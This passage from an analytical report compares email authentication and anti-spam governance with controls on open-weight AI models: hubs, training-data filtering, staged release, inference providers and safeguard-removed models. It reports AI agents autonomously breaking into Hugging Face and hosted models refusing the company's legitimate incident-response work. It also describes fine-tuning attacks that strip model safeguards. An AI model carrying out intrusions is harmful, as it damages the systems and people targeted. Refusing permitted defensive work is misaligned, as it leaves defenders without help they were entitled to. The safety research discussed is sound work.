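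An earlier US government mandate was stricter and seems to have worked. In 2017 the government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to the "reject" setting. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption across the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a government can order its own agencies to comply, while Google and Yahoo were dealing with businesses all over the world and risked losing mail their users wanted. But it suggests that the companies' results were weak partly because they required too little.

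Authentication doesn't stop a spammer who registers a domain and sets it up correctly. AutoSPF cites a finding by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that 89% of the messages blocked as spam had passed the authentication checks. The providers still needed their classifiers to catch those messages. Spam's share of email had begun to fall more than a decade before 2024, so the bulk-sender rules can't be the reason spam became tolerable. They are evidence of how much power the large providers had gained by then.

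### The standards and volunteer lists came first

Someone who gives the volunteers more credit could reply that the large companies were enforcing other people's ideas. Google required DMARC in 2024, but by Gamba and colleagues' account the standard dated from 2012, and SPF and DKIM were older still. The complaint limit also depends on these standards, because if a provider can't tell which domain sent a message, a spammer can run up complaints against another domain. Blocklist operators had also made it normal to refuse mail from a sender with a bad record.

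This reply is right about what the large companies needed, but it doesn't show that the standards would have spread without those companies. DMARC had been available for about five years when the US government found that only around 14% of its agencies had adopted it. Domain owners have to do the work of adopting DMARC, but much of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise receive forged mail. The large providers gave domain owners a stronger reason to adopt it by making delivery to the providers' users depend on it.

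The two groups also overlapped. DKIM, for example, combined earlier designs from Yahoo and the network equipment company Cisco. It seems that engineers from many organizations made it possible to identify senders, and that a few companies then had the power to require identification. This suggests that a model hub would need a reliable way to identify publishers before strict rules could do much good.

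### Model hubs as the counterpart

Most sharing of open-weight models passes through a few hubs, so a hub could set conditions on publishers much as Gmail did on senders. This is an inference from email. The details are open, but a hub might require anyone whose models exceed 10,000 downloads a month to verify their identity, name the base model and publish safety test results. Like Gmail's threshold, this would exempt most hobbyists and apply to the publishers with the widest reach. Someone who refused could post the files elsewhere but would lose the hub's audience and free distribution.

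Hugging Face is in the best position to impose such conditions, and the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. When announcing the deal, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the hub would remain open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. Nvidia could keep these promises and still decide what publishers must do to stay on the site.

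Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Relying on hubs carries this risk because a hub with enough power to make publishers follow rules also has enough to favor its owner's models. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. It might also be too lenient, since it sells chips to people who run models and would gain little from having fewer models to run.

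Hubs would also have much less data to learn from than mailbox providers do. Gmail's users see the spam that gets through and can report it within minutes. When someone downloads a model and uses it for fraud, the victim probably doesn't know which model was involved, and the hub sees only the download. A hub can test the files it hosts, but outside researchers can too, so its size gives it less of an advantage. Hubs therefore have a closer equivalent to the large mailbox companies' power over senders than to their pooled data. Inference providers have data more like that of mailbox providers, because they can see how customers use a model.

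Some specialists in AI safety do give hubs a central place. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a plan for managing the risks of the most capable open-weight models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that once a developer has released the weights, checking customers' identities and monitoring use fall to distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model, which they call "the main remaining levers". They name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as places where outsiders can inspect a model after release. They also concede that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. Z.AI has an interest in other companies sharing the burden, though the framework also gives developers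 plenty to do.

Tse and colleagues cite the UK government's AI Security Institute in support, but the institute's own claims are more modest. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, makes two points in favor of hubs. Stopping downloads can slow the spread of a dangerous model even though existing copies remain, and tools for tracing a model's origin probably won't be widely used until distribution platforms build them in. But the institute's researchers rated two other measures among the most important: removing dangerous material from the training data, and giving auditors full access to a model before its developer decides whether to release it.

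## Two views that look beyond the hubs: act before release, or defend the target

Both of those measures take effect before anyone can download the model. Some researchers think most of the useful work has to happen then, because a developer can't recall the weights after release. Others would rather stop misuse where it would do harm, such as in the inbox of someone about to receive a phishing email. The two groups have little else in common, but both doubt that anyone can control the spread of models the way mailbox providers control the spread of mail.

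### The case for acting before release

The first view is that developers should act before release, because they can do little once other people have the weights. Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for open-weight models into five kinds, four of which come before full release: choosing the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing what the model can do after tampering, and giving a limited group access first. The fifth is tracing models after release, which does more to help people study misuse than to prevent it.

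Email is only a loose parallel. The mail industry could add sender checks decades late because server owners could install them and refuse mail from servers that lacked them. Nobody can add safeguards this way to a copy of a model on someone else's hard drive. So if leaving out a safeguard at the start caused problems for email, it should cause worse ones for open-weight models.

Safeguards that developers add late in training don't last. Researchers who invent tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights).

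Developers also report little work of this kind. For each of ten leading developers, Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the model downloaded most in 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing its model after harmful fine-tuning, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Companies may do more than they document, but as of October 2025 acting before release was mostly a proposal.

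### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the more promising idea of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Safety training mostly suppresses such knowledge without removing it, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back out. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach those models the missing subject.

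The design resembles a spam filter. Software first searched every training document for terms from a list, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier trained on expert-labeled examples then examined the rest, to separate instructions for making a pathogen from ordinary health advice, such as covering your cough. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

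O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. This was 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it removed only 5%. Both removed a good deal of harmless text because the team preferred false positives to missed documents.

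The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing them on real weapons knowledge would be risky, so the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts from neighboring areas. But a model could score 46% on this test by always picking the longest of the four answers, when random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

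The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defenses. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't weaken them either, though it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a rival method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

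The filter did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the papers. Filtering also does not seem to work on behavior such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and fails for attitudes, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

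The result is impressive, but large gaps remain between it and a policy. The models were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, cite another test in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to create. That cost would stop most amateurs, but only one person has to pay it, because that person can then upload the retrained model for everybody else.

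### Deciding what to release

Tse and colleagues turn the before-release view into a procedure. They propose that a developer judge a model by what a well-funded team could make it do after stripping its safeguards, because such a team could publish the result for people with no skill. The developer then weighs this danger against society's ability to withstand it and classifies the model as green, yellow or red. A green model poses an acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model is tolerable only with precautions, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. A red model exceeds a limit that the developer set in advance, for example on biological threats, so the developer withholds it.

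Under this scheme, the same ability counts as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, which seems right. The scheme is less helpful about where to draw the lines between zones. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgment and give no formula, and the person making that judgment usually works for a company that wants to release the model. If a developer learns too late that a published model belongs in the red zone, the scheme offers no option except leaving everyone else to deal with the problem.

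Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released the model in August 2026. By the company's account, vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then a wider group got access, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This looks like a real change, because the GLM-4.5 documentation that Casper and colleagues checked the year before mentioned none of their five kinds of safeguard. But Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found, or what finding would have led Z.AI to keep the weights private.

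According to Tse and colleagues, European Union law requires providers of openly licensed general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the accompanying Code of Practice as a voluntary guide to compliance. The code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because its drafters recognized how hard it is to monitor open weights afterwards.

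The rule on modifiers probably doesn't cover most fine-tuning. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes barely changes the model's general capabilities. Removing a model's refusals is a harder case, because it may take very little training and still raise the risk a lot. Even if the person who does this counts as a provider, an anonymous uploader may ignore duties that a company with an office in Europe will take seriously.

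All of this also depends on what other developers do. Özcan and colleagues, who want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026), the founder of the Drupal web-publishing software proposes a test for governments that takes this into account. He argues that before blocking a release, a government should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and evidence that blocking would reduce the danger and not just move it to another country. He accepts that release is irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restriction, but as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that met the first condition.

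### Stopping harm where it lands

The mail industry concentrated on stopping spam when it was sent and, above all, when it arrived. Nobody controlled it by policing the software used to write it, since a spammer could compose an advertisement in any word processor. On the second view, AI misuse calls for the same approach, whoever made the model and however the user got it.

AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024, is the clearest statement of this view and uses email as its main example. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline has moved and ask her to open an attachment. Plenty of honest emails do the same. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked page, which the model writing the message has no access to. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a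 developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defenses are existing email scanners and blacklists of web addresses, which work equally well against phishing emails written by people.

They apply the same reasoning to other harms. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory technique, so the only way to guarantee that a model wouldn't help is to have it refuse to discuss bioengineering. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. In each case the model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad, so it will both miss abuse and refuse innocent people.

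Narayanan and Kapoor therefore judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools, given existing defenses. Using a framework they had developed with a large group of co-authors, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. A danger can be serious even if open models add little to it, so a low rating does not mean that a use is harmless.

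Marginal risk is the right thing to assess, but assessing it one release at a time has a weakness when developers release models every few weeks. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release passes the test, and after twenty of them the world may be much more dangerous than anyone would have accepted in one step. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about risks that build up over successive releases. The 2024 verdict on cybersecurity is also old by now, and someone would need to repeat the comparison with current models and defenses.

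*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to the essay, objects to its sweeping title. It argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because that material is wrong however it is used. They also acknowledge that closed models have a notable advantage, since a company that sees all of a customer's requests can review hundreds of them and spot a pattern that no single request would reveal.

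They acknowledge a drawback to their view. When developers don't prevent misuse, everyone else has to defend against it. People have to learn to distrust realistic video, and companies have to buy better scanners. Similarly, mailbox providers and their customers paid for email filters, while spammers paid for very little.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, was itself attacked in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

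Hugging Face's security staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried models hosted by another company, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff needed to submit large quantities of real attack commands, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own hardware to reconstruct a timeline of around 17,600 logged events. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) identifies the model as Z.AI's GLM 5.2, which has about 753 billion parameters. Running it on their own hardware also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials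 inside the company.

The incident is good evidence for one part of the second view. The hosted models lacked context, as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, and this time that led to a refusal that hurt the defender. The incident also raises a problem for filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. A version of GLM 5.2 trained without material about hacking would probably have been much less useful for analyzing a hack, and Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity among the areas where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the harmful ability from the helpful one.

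The incident doesn't prove that defenders need open weights. A hosting company could check the identity of security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them, although the logs would then leave the victim's machines. The incident also isn't much of a guide to attacks with open-weight models. Six days after the disclosure, Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reported that OpenAI's own models had carried out the intrusion. The headline also overstates GLM's role, since Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion and GLM helped to explain it afterwards.

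### Which harms have a defended target

The second view works best where an intermediary can block the attack before it reaches the victim. Phishing is the clearest case, because the mailbox provider can block the message and the browser can block the page, whichever model wrote the text. Even here, AI may weaken the defense. Spam filters learn from thousands of near-identical copies, but a model can write a different message for every recipient. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to produce persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. Filters would then have to rely more on the sender's record and on the link or attachment, which are harder to change for every message.

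Computer networks also have defenders, but their capabilities vary widely. Hugging Face had its own monitoring, a security team and enough hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, while a dentist's office has none of these. For this kind of harm the two views can complement each other, because a staged release gives defenders time with a new model before attackers have it. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and the dentist's office benefits by installing the updates.

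The person shown in a sexual image made without consent, however, has no filter that could refuse it, and may not know it exists. Social media companies can limit how far the image spreads, but someone can make it at home and send it privately to the victim's classmates or employer. Making images of child abuse is a crime even if they never spread. Precautions before release, such as keeping sexual material and pictures of children out of the same training set, therefore matter more for these kinds of images. Casper and colleagues found that few developers report taking such precautions. They examined image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, and only two had documentation that mentioned choosing data for safety. Older models are already on people's computers, so better precautions will help only as users move to newer ones.

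Neither view helps much against political disinformation. Its target is the reader's judgment, and few people would want a company to guard that the way Gmail guards an inbox. Filtering the training data wouldn't help either, because propagandists need fluent writing more than any particular fact. Tse and colleagues suggest teaching people to check what they read, which is worth doing anyway but a weak defense compared with a spam filter.

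The disagreement matters most for biological weapons. A mailbox provider can let through one bad message in a thousand and still do well, whereas a single successful release of a dangerous pathogen could be a catastrophe. That is a strong reason to act before a model's release, and O'Brien and colleagues managed to leave out the kind of precise knowledge an attacker would need. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that information is only part of what he needs. He must also obtain materials, grow the organism without infecting himself and find a way to spread it. Some of those steps involve other people, who can refuse to help. For example, Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order for dangerous sequences. A supplier that does this can turn away a customer without knowing which model he used, but screening achieves little if he can buy the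 same sequence from a supplier that doesn't screen.

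## Who is in a position to refuse a model?

A spammer has to go through the mailbox provider that the recipient chose. Someone who wants to use an open-weight model chooses the hub, the software and the machines, so he can look for ones that will accept him. This is the main reason no supplier of models has quite the power of a receiving mail server. The closest counterpart is a service that receives a model's output, such as a mailbox provider that receives a phishing email written by a model. Suppliers can also refuse people, but this achieves less when those people can easily go elsewhere.

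Somebody could refuse a model at seven points. The costs in the last column are inferred from how these services work, not measured.

| Decision | Who can refuse | What they can see | Cost of going elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an upload | Model hub | The files, the uploader's description and the account's history | A new account or another hub, perhaps with a smaller audience |
| Serving a download | Model hub, or a publisher who restricts access | An internet address, and an account if the model requires one | Very low if anyone else hosts a copy |
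| Loading a file | Developer of the software that runs the model | The file, but usually not what the user does with it | Minutes to install another program |
| Offering a model as a service | Inference provider | The account, the payment and every request | Low for popular models, higher for derivatives that few providers run |
| Renting out machines | Cloud company | The account, the payment and the amount of computing, but seldom the model | Moderate: another cloud, or buying hardware |
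| Approving a model for work | The company that would use it | Documentation, its own tests and use on its own systems | The publisher loses one customer |
| Receiving the output | Mailbox provider, social network, bank or other outside service | The message or transaction and the sender's record, but not the model | High: the attacker needs another route to the same victim |

### Uploads and downloads at a hub

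A hub has its best chance to refuse a model when somebody uploads it, because it then has both the complete file and the account responsible. But the file is hard to interpret without running it, so the label is easiest to check. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of 2 million models on Hugging Face, relied on the metadata the hub stores for each model, such as its name, task, tags and creation date. Uploaders write much of this themselves. Those who remove a model's safeguards often advertise this because their users are looking for it, but they would stop if the hub banned every model with "uncensored" in its name. The hub would then have to test the models, which is expensive with more than 3 million on the site.

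According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face launched its hub without public terms of service or a content policy, and its first terms, dated May 31, 2021, included very little about what people could upload. The company wrote more detailed rules after a controversy over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan.

Many safeguard-removed models have stayed up since then. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The hub had flagged 1,916 of these, about one in six, as unsuitable for some audiences. A flag adds a warning to the model's page but doesn't remove the model. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. The popular ones account for a good part of that, since the ten most downloaded each had more than 2.5 million.

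*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 pages on Hugging Face associated with safeguard removal. Only 3,471 of these held original models, while 8,164 held re-uploaded compressed copies. Removing only the originals would therefore leave most of the pages in place. For every original a hub took down, it would also need to find more than two copies on average. Compression changes the file, so a simple search for identical files would miss the copies.

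Partnership on AI points out that hubs enforce their rules through user logins, which works better against people who upload models than people who download them. A publisher can "gate" a model, so that users must accept conditions or give their contact details before downloading it. However, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that gated models made up only about 3.6% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, and for most of those the user only had to accept conditions. A gate also stops working once anyone with access uploads an ungated copy.

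Nobody knows what share of all use begins with a download from Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues had the hub's own records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, and they counted each user at most once a day. Even so, downloads are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that a company may download a model once and run it on its own machines indefinitely, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly. Some users also get their models from ModelScope or from cloud companies' copies. Lambert and Brand still consider Hugging Face the primary destination for open models, and found that its downloads broadly track the other available measures of use.

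### Software on the user's own machine

People who run a model at home usually need a program to load the file, and many download a version that someone has already compressed or converted for that program. This has made a few repackagers important. Longpre and colleagues found that in the year to August 2025, three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, more than any company that trains models.

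A repackager could decline to convert a dangerous model, and the developer of a program that runs models could make it reject the file. This might put off casual users, who take whatever the program's menu offers. It wouldn't delay anyone else for long, because they can convert the model themselves, use a different program, or delete the check if the program is open source. Spam filters work partly because the people receiving the email want them to, whereas a filter that blocks models on a home computer has to work against the owner, who chose the model.

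Some developers also do not want to refuse models whose safeguards have been removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to such a model.

### Inference providers and clouds

Among the suppliers, an inference provider is the most like a mail server, since customers need its cooperation for every request. It is stricter in one way, because a mail server accepts mail from strangers by default, while an inference provider typically offers only models it has chosen to install. The publisher of a model with its safeguards removed can't make any provider run it.

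The best public data on hosted use come from gateways, companies that pass customers' requests on to many providers. The gateway OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, and their paper, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), put the open-weight share at about a third by late 2025. By mid-April 2026 it was just under half, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), though open-weight models received only about 15% of the money customers spent. At Vercel, which runs a gateway for software developers, the share grew even faster, from about 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

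Total traffic has also grown. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's customers used 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 58 trillion in July 2026. In the week ending November 22 they used 210 trillion, of which Chinese models handled 111 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Yicai counts by country, so this figure isn't an open-weight share.

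These percentages probably overstate open-weight models' share of all AI use. A company that only wants a closed model can buy it directly from the developer and has little need for a gateway. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's figures, partly because they thought the site attracted demand for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models account for about a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. The shares are uncertain, but the volume is large enough that inference providers could observe a lot of misuse if they looked for it.

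So far, gateways at least don't seem to monitor requests very closely. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter records the time, model, provider and length of each request, but not normally its text. To learn what people use models for, OpenRouter ran a topic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. That is enough to compare programming with role-play, but far too little to catch a fraudster. Closer monitoring would reduce customers' privacy and cost the provider money, which it may not have if open models bring in so little per token.

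A customer refused by one provider can usually find another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the providers visible to AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares providers and routes requests between them. In the last quarter of 2025, 24 of the 29 providers offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If 20 of those 24 had agreed to refuse a customer, the customer would still have had four to choose from.

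Li and colleagues found that providers of the same model differ in speed, maximum input length and how they report errors, so software that works with one may fail with another. But honest customers have good reasons to make their software easy to move between providers. In one comparison, choosing among providers cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with buying it from the official source. The tools that businesses use to get a lower price will also help abusers switch providers after losing an account.

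This applies to well-known models in their original form. Someone who wants an obscure derivative with its safeguards removed may find no provider that offers it, and would then have to rent machines from a cloud company and install the model himself. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many processors they are using. It doesn't normally inspect what a customer runs, and many of its customers would leave if it did, so it mostly has to wait for a complaint. The customer can then move to another cloud. Even a 375-gigabyte model takes less than an hour to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, though setting everything up again takes longer.

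### Companies that approve models and services that receive their output

Businesses also decide which models their staff and products may use. Constellation Research reports that in June 2026 about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway was running an open-weight model in production. Such a company can ask for test results, insist on a known publisher, or allow only versions that its security team has examined. Refusing a model protects the company's own data and customers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using that model.

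These decisions can still influence publishers who want business customers, much as Gmail's rules influenced companies that send newsletters. If enough large buyers required safety tests before approving a model, developers would have a commercial reason to run them. The requirement would not affect a hobbyist who removes safeguards for other hobbyists.

An outside service that receives a model's output can do more, because the attacker can't switch to a different service. A scammer whose email Gmail refuses can't reach that Gmail account by switching to another model, hub or cloud. He has to phone the victim, try a different message or find someone else to defraud. But if a user only wants instructions to read on his own screen, no outside service can refuse them.

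### Why refusal matters more for the largest models

The power of clouds and inference providers depends heavily on the size of the model. GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion, has roughly 750 billion parameters. It takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 375 at half a byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the larger version needs ten processors and the smaller one five, before counting memory for the text the model is working on. In practice someone would probably use a standard machine with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes and can hold only the smaller version.

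Few people own such a machine, so most who want to use one must rent it from a cloud company, which can refuse them. Prices vary a lot, but at an assumed $3 an hour for each processor, renting eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. An individual might pay for an afternoon, and a criminal group could afford the month.

Someone running a 4-gigabyte, 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop doesn't need a cloud or inference provider, so he could keep using the model even if every provider banned it.

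Usage figures fit this division between models that people download and models that they rent. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads they tracked. In their data on the leading open models on OpenRouter, by contrast, two giant DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, handled as much as 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025. MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi released in December 2025, reached 27.2% by January without a matching rise in downloads. This is possible because an inference provider can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

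The download figures alone shouldn't cause much alarm. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, though a few very large models raised the mean to 20.8 billion. Many small models do jobs such as sorting images or searching documents, and would be little help to a criminal. The models that matter most here are small enough to run on a home computer and good enough to be dangerous.

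If only the largest models have a dangerous ability, refusal by clouds and providers could therefore exclude many people from using it. Tse and colleagues similarly say that the cost of running and fine-tuning such models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But those actors are also the most able to buy their own hardware or set up a company that looks legitimate to a cloud provider. Refusal would work best against people who have the skill to misuse a large model but not much money.

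Compression weakens this protection, but only up to a point. Even at one bit per parameter, a 750-billion-parameter model would need about 94 gigabytes, and its answers would probably become much worse well before it was compressed that far.

The design of many large models also makes them easier to run at home. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory, because different tokens use different ones. But if each parameter takes up half a byte, the computer reads only about 18.5 gigabytes per token. A workstation with enough ordinary memory, reading 200 gigabytes a second, could therefore produce at most about ten tokens a second. One patient person could use a model at that speed, though it would be too slow for a business with many customers.

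Better small models are a bigger problem, because they could make the large ones unnecessary. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are meant to run on modest hardware, including consumer graphics processors, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The 20-billion-parameter version needs about 10 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. By May 2026 it had 68.3 million downloads, the most of any model in its size class in Lambert and Brand's count.

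How long refusal stays useful depends on how quickly small models catch up. Suppose some harmful task needs a 750-billion-parameter model today. If the required size halved every year, an 8-billion-parameter model could do the task in about six and a half years. If it fell by three quarters a year, an 8-billion-parameter model could do it in a little over three years. The real rate surely differs between tasks, and it may be slower for tasks that need a lot of obscure knowledge, because a small model has less room to store facts. A law that required cloud providers to check only customers who run models above a fixed size would therefore cover fewer dangerous abilities each year, even if every provider obeyed it.

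## Can a model's origin be proved as a sender's can?

A hub that bans a publisher has to recognize that publisher's next upload, and a company that approves a model has to know it downloaded the right file. Both need some proof of a model's origin. Mailbox providers needed similar proof about senders, and the mail industry eventually supplied it with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These standards work well when a message arrives unchanged but badly when someone alters it on the way. People alter open-weight models all the time, so email's trouble with altered messages matters most here.

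### A forged message

Suppose a fraudster writes to Ben, whose mailbox is at example.net, and pretends to be Ben's bank, bank.example. The simplest check Ben's provider can make is whether the sending machine is authorized. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) sets out the present form of SPF, under which a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send mail in the domain's name. Ben's provider takes the domain from the return address in the MAIL command, here bank.example, looks up its list in the DNS, and checks the connecting machine's IP address against it. The fraudster's machine isn't on the bank's list, so the message fails the SPF check.

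DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a signature instead. The bank's mail server uses a private key, which only the bank holds, to compute a signature from the text of the message and some of its header lines. The bank publishes a matching public key in the DNS. With that key, Ben's provider can verify that the bank's server signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. Without the private key, the fraudster can't produce a valid signature for bank.example.

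The fraudster can get past both checks by using his own domain. He registers offers.example, lists his machine in its SPF record, signs the message with his own DKIM key and gives a return address at offers.example. SPF and DKIM now pass because he controls that domain. But Ben never sees the return address, only the "From" line, where the fraudster has still written bank.example.

DMARC closes this gap. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) is the current version of the standard and replaced two older documents in May 2026. Ben's provider compares the domain in the "From" line with the domains that SPF and DKIM have verified, and the message passes if at least one matches. By default, news.bank.example and mail.bank.example count as a match because they belong to one organization, although the bank can require identical names. The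 domains offers.example and bank.example have different owners, so the forged message fails the check. The provider then looks up how the bank wants it to handle such mail, but it doesn't have to comply.

A pass means only that the owner of the domain authorized its use. It doesn't identify the person at the bank who wrote the message, because none of the three standards checks the part of an address before the @ sign. Herr and Levine also warn that a pass does not guarantee that delivery would be "safe or desirable". The fraudster could register bank-alerts.example, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check, because DMARC does not protect against lookalike names. Most of the spam that Cloudflare blocked had also passed authentication. Authentication does give a provider a verified name to attach complaints to, so that a sender's record follows the domain.

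### A forwarded message

Legitimate mail can fail the same checks. Suppose Ben's old university gave him an address at alumni.example that forwards everything to example.net, and Ana writes to that address from example.org. When the university's server forwards her message, the return address is still Ana's, but the connecting machine belongs to the university. SPF checks only the last machine to handle the message, and that machine isn't on example.org's list, so the check fails. SPF can't distinguish this forwarding from forgery.

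A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding because it travels with the message, and the university's server changes nothing that the signature covers. The signature's domain matches Ana's "From" line, so the message passes DMARC. The revised standard therefore forbids domains from relying on SPF alone if they ask receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC.

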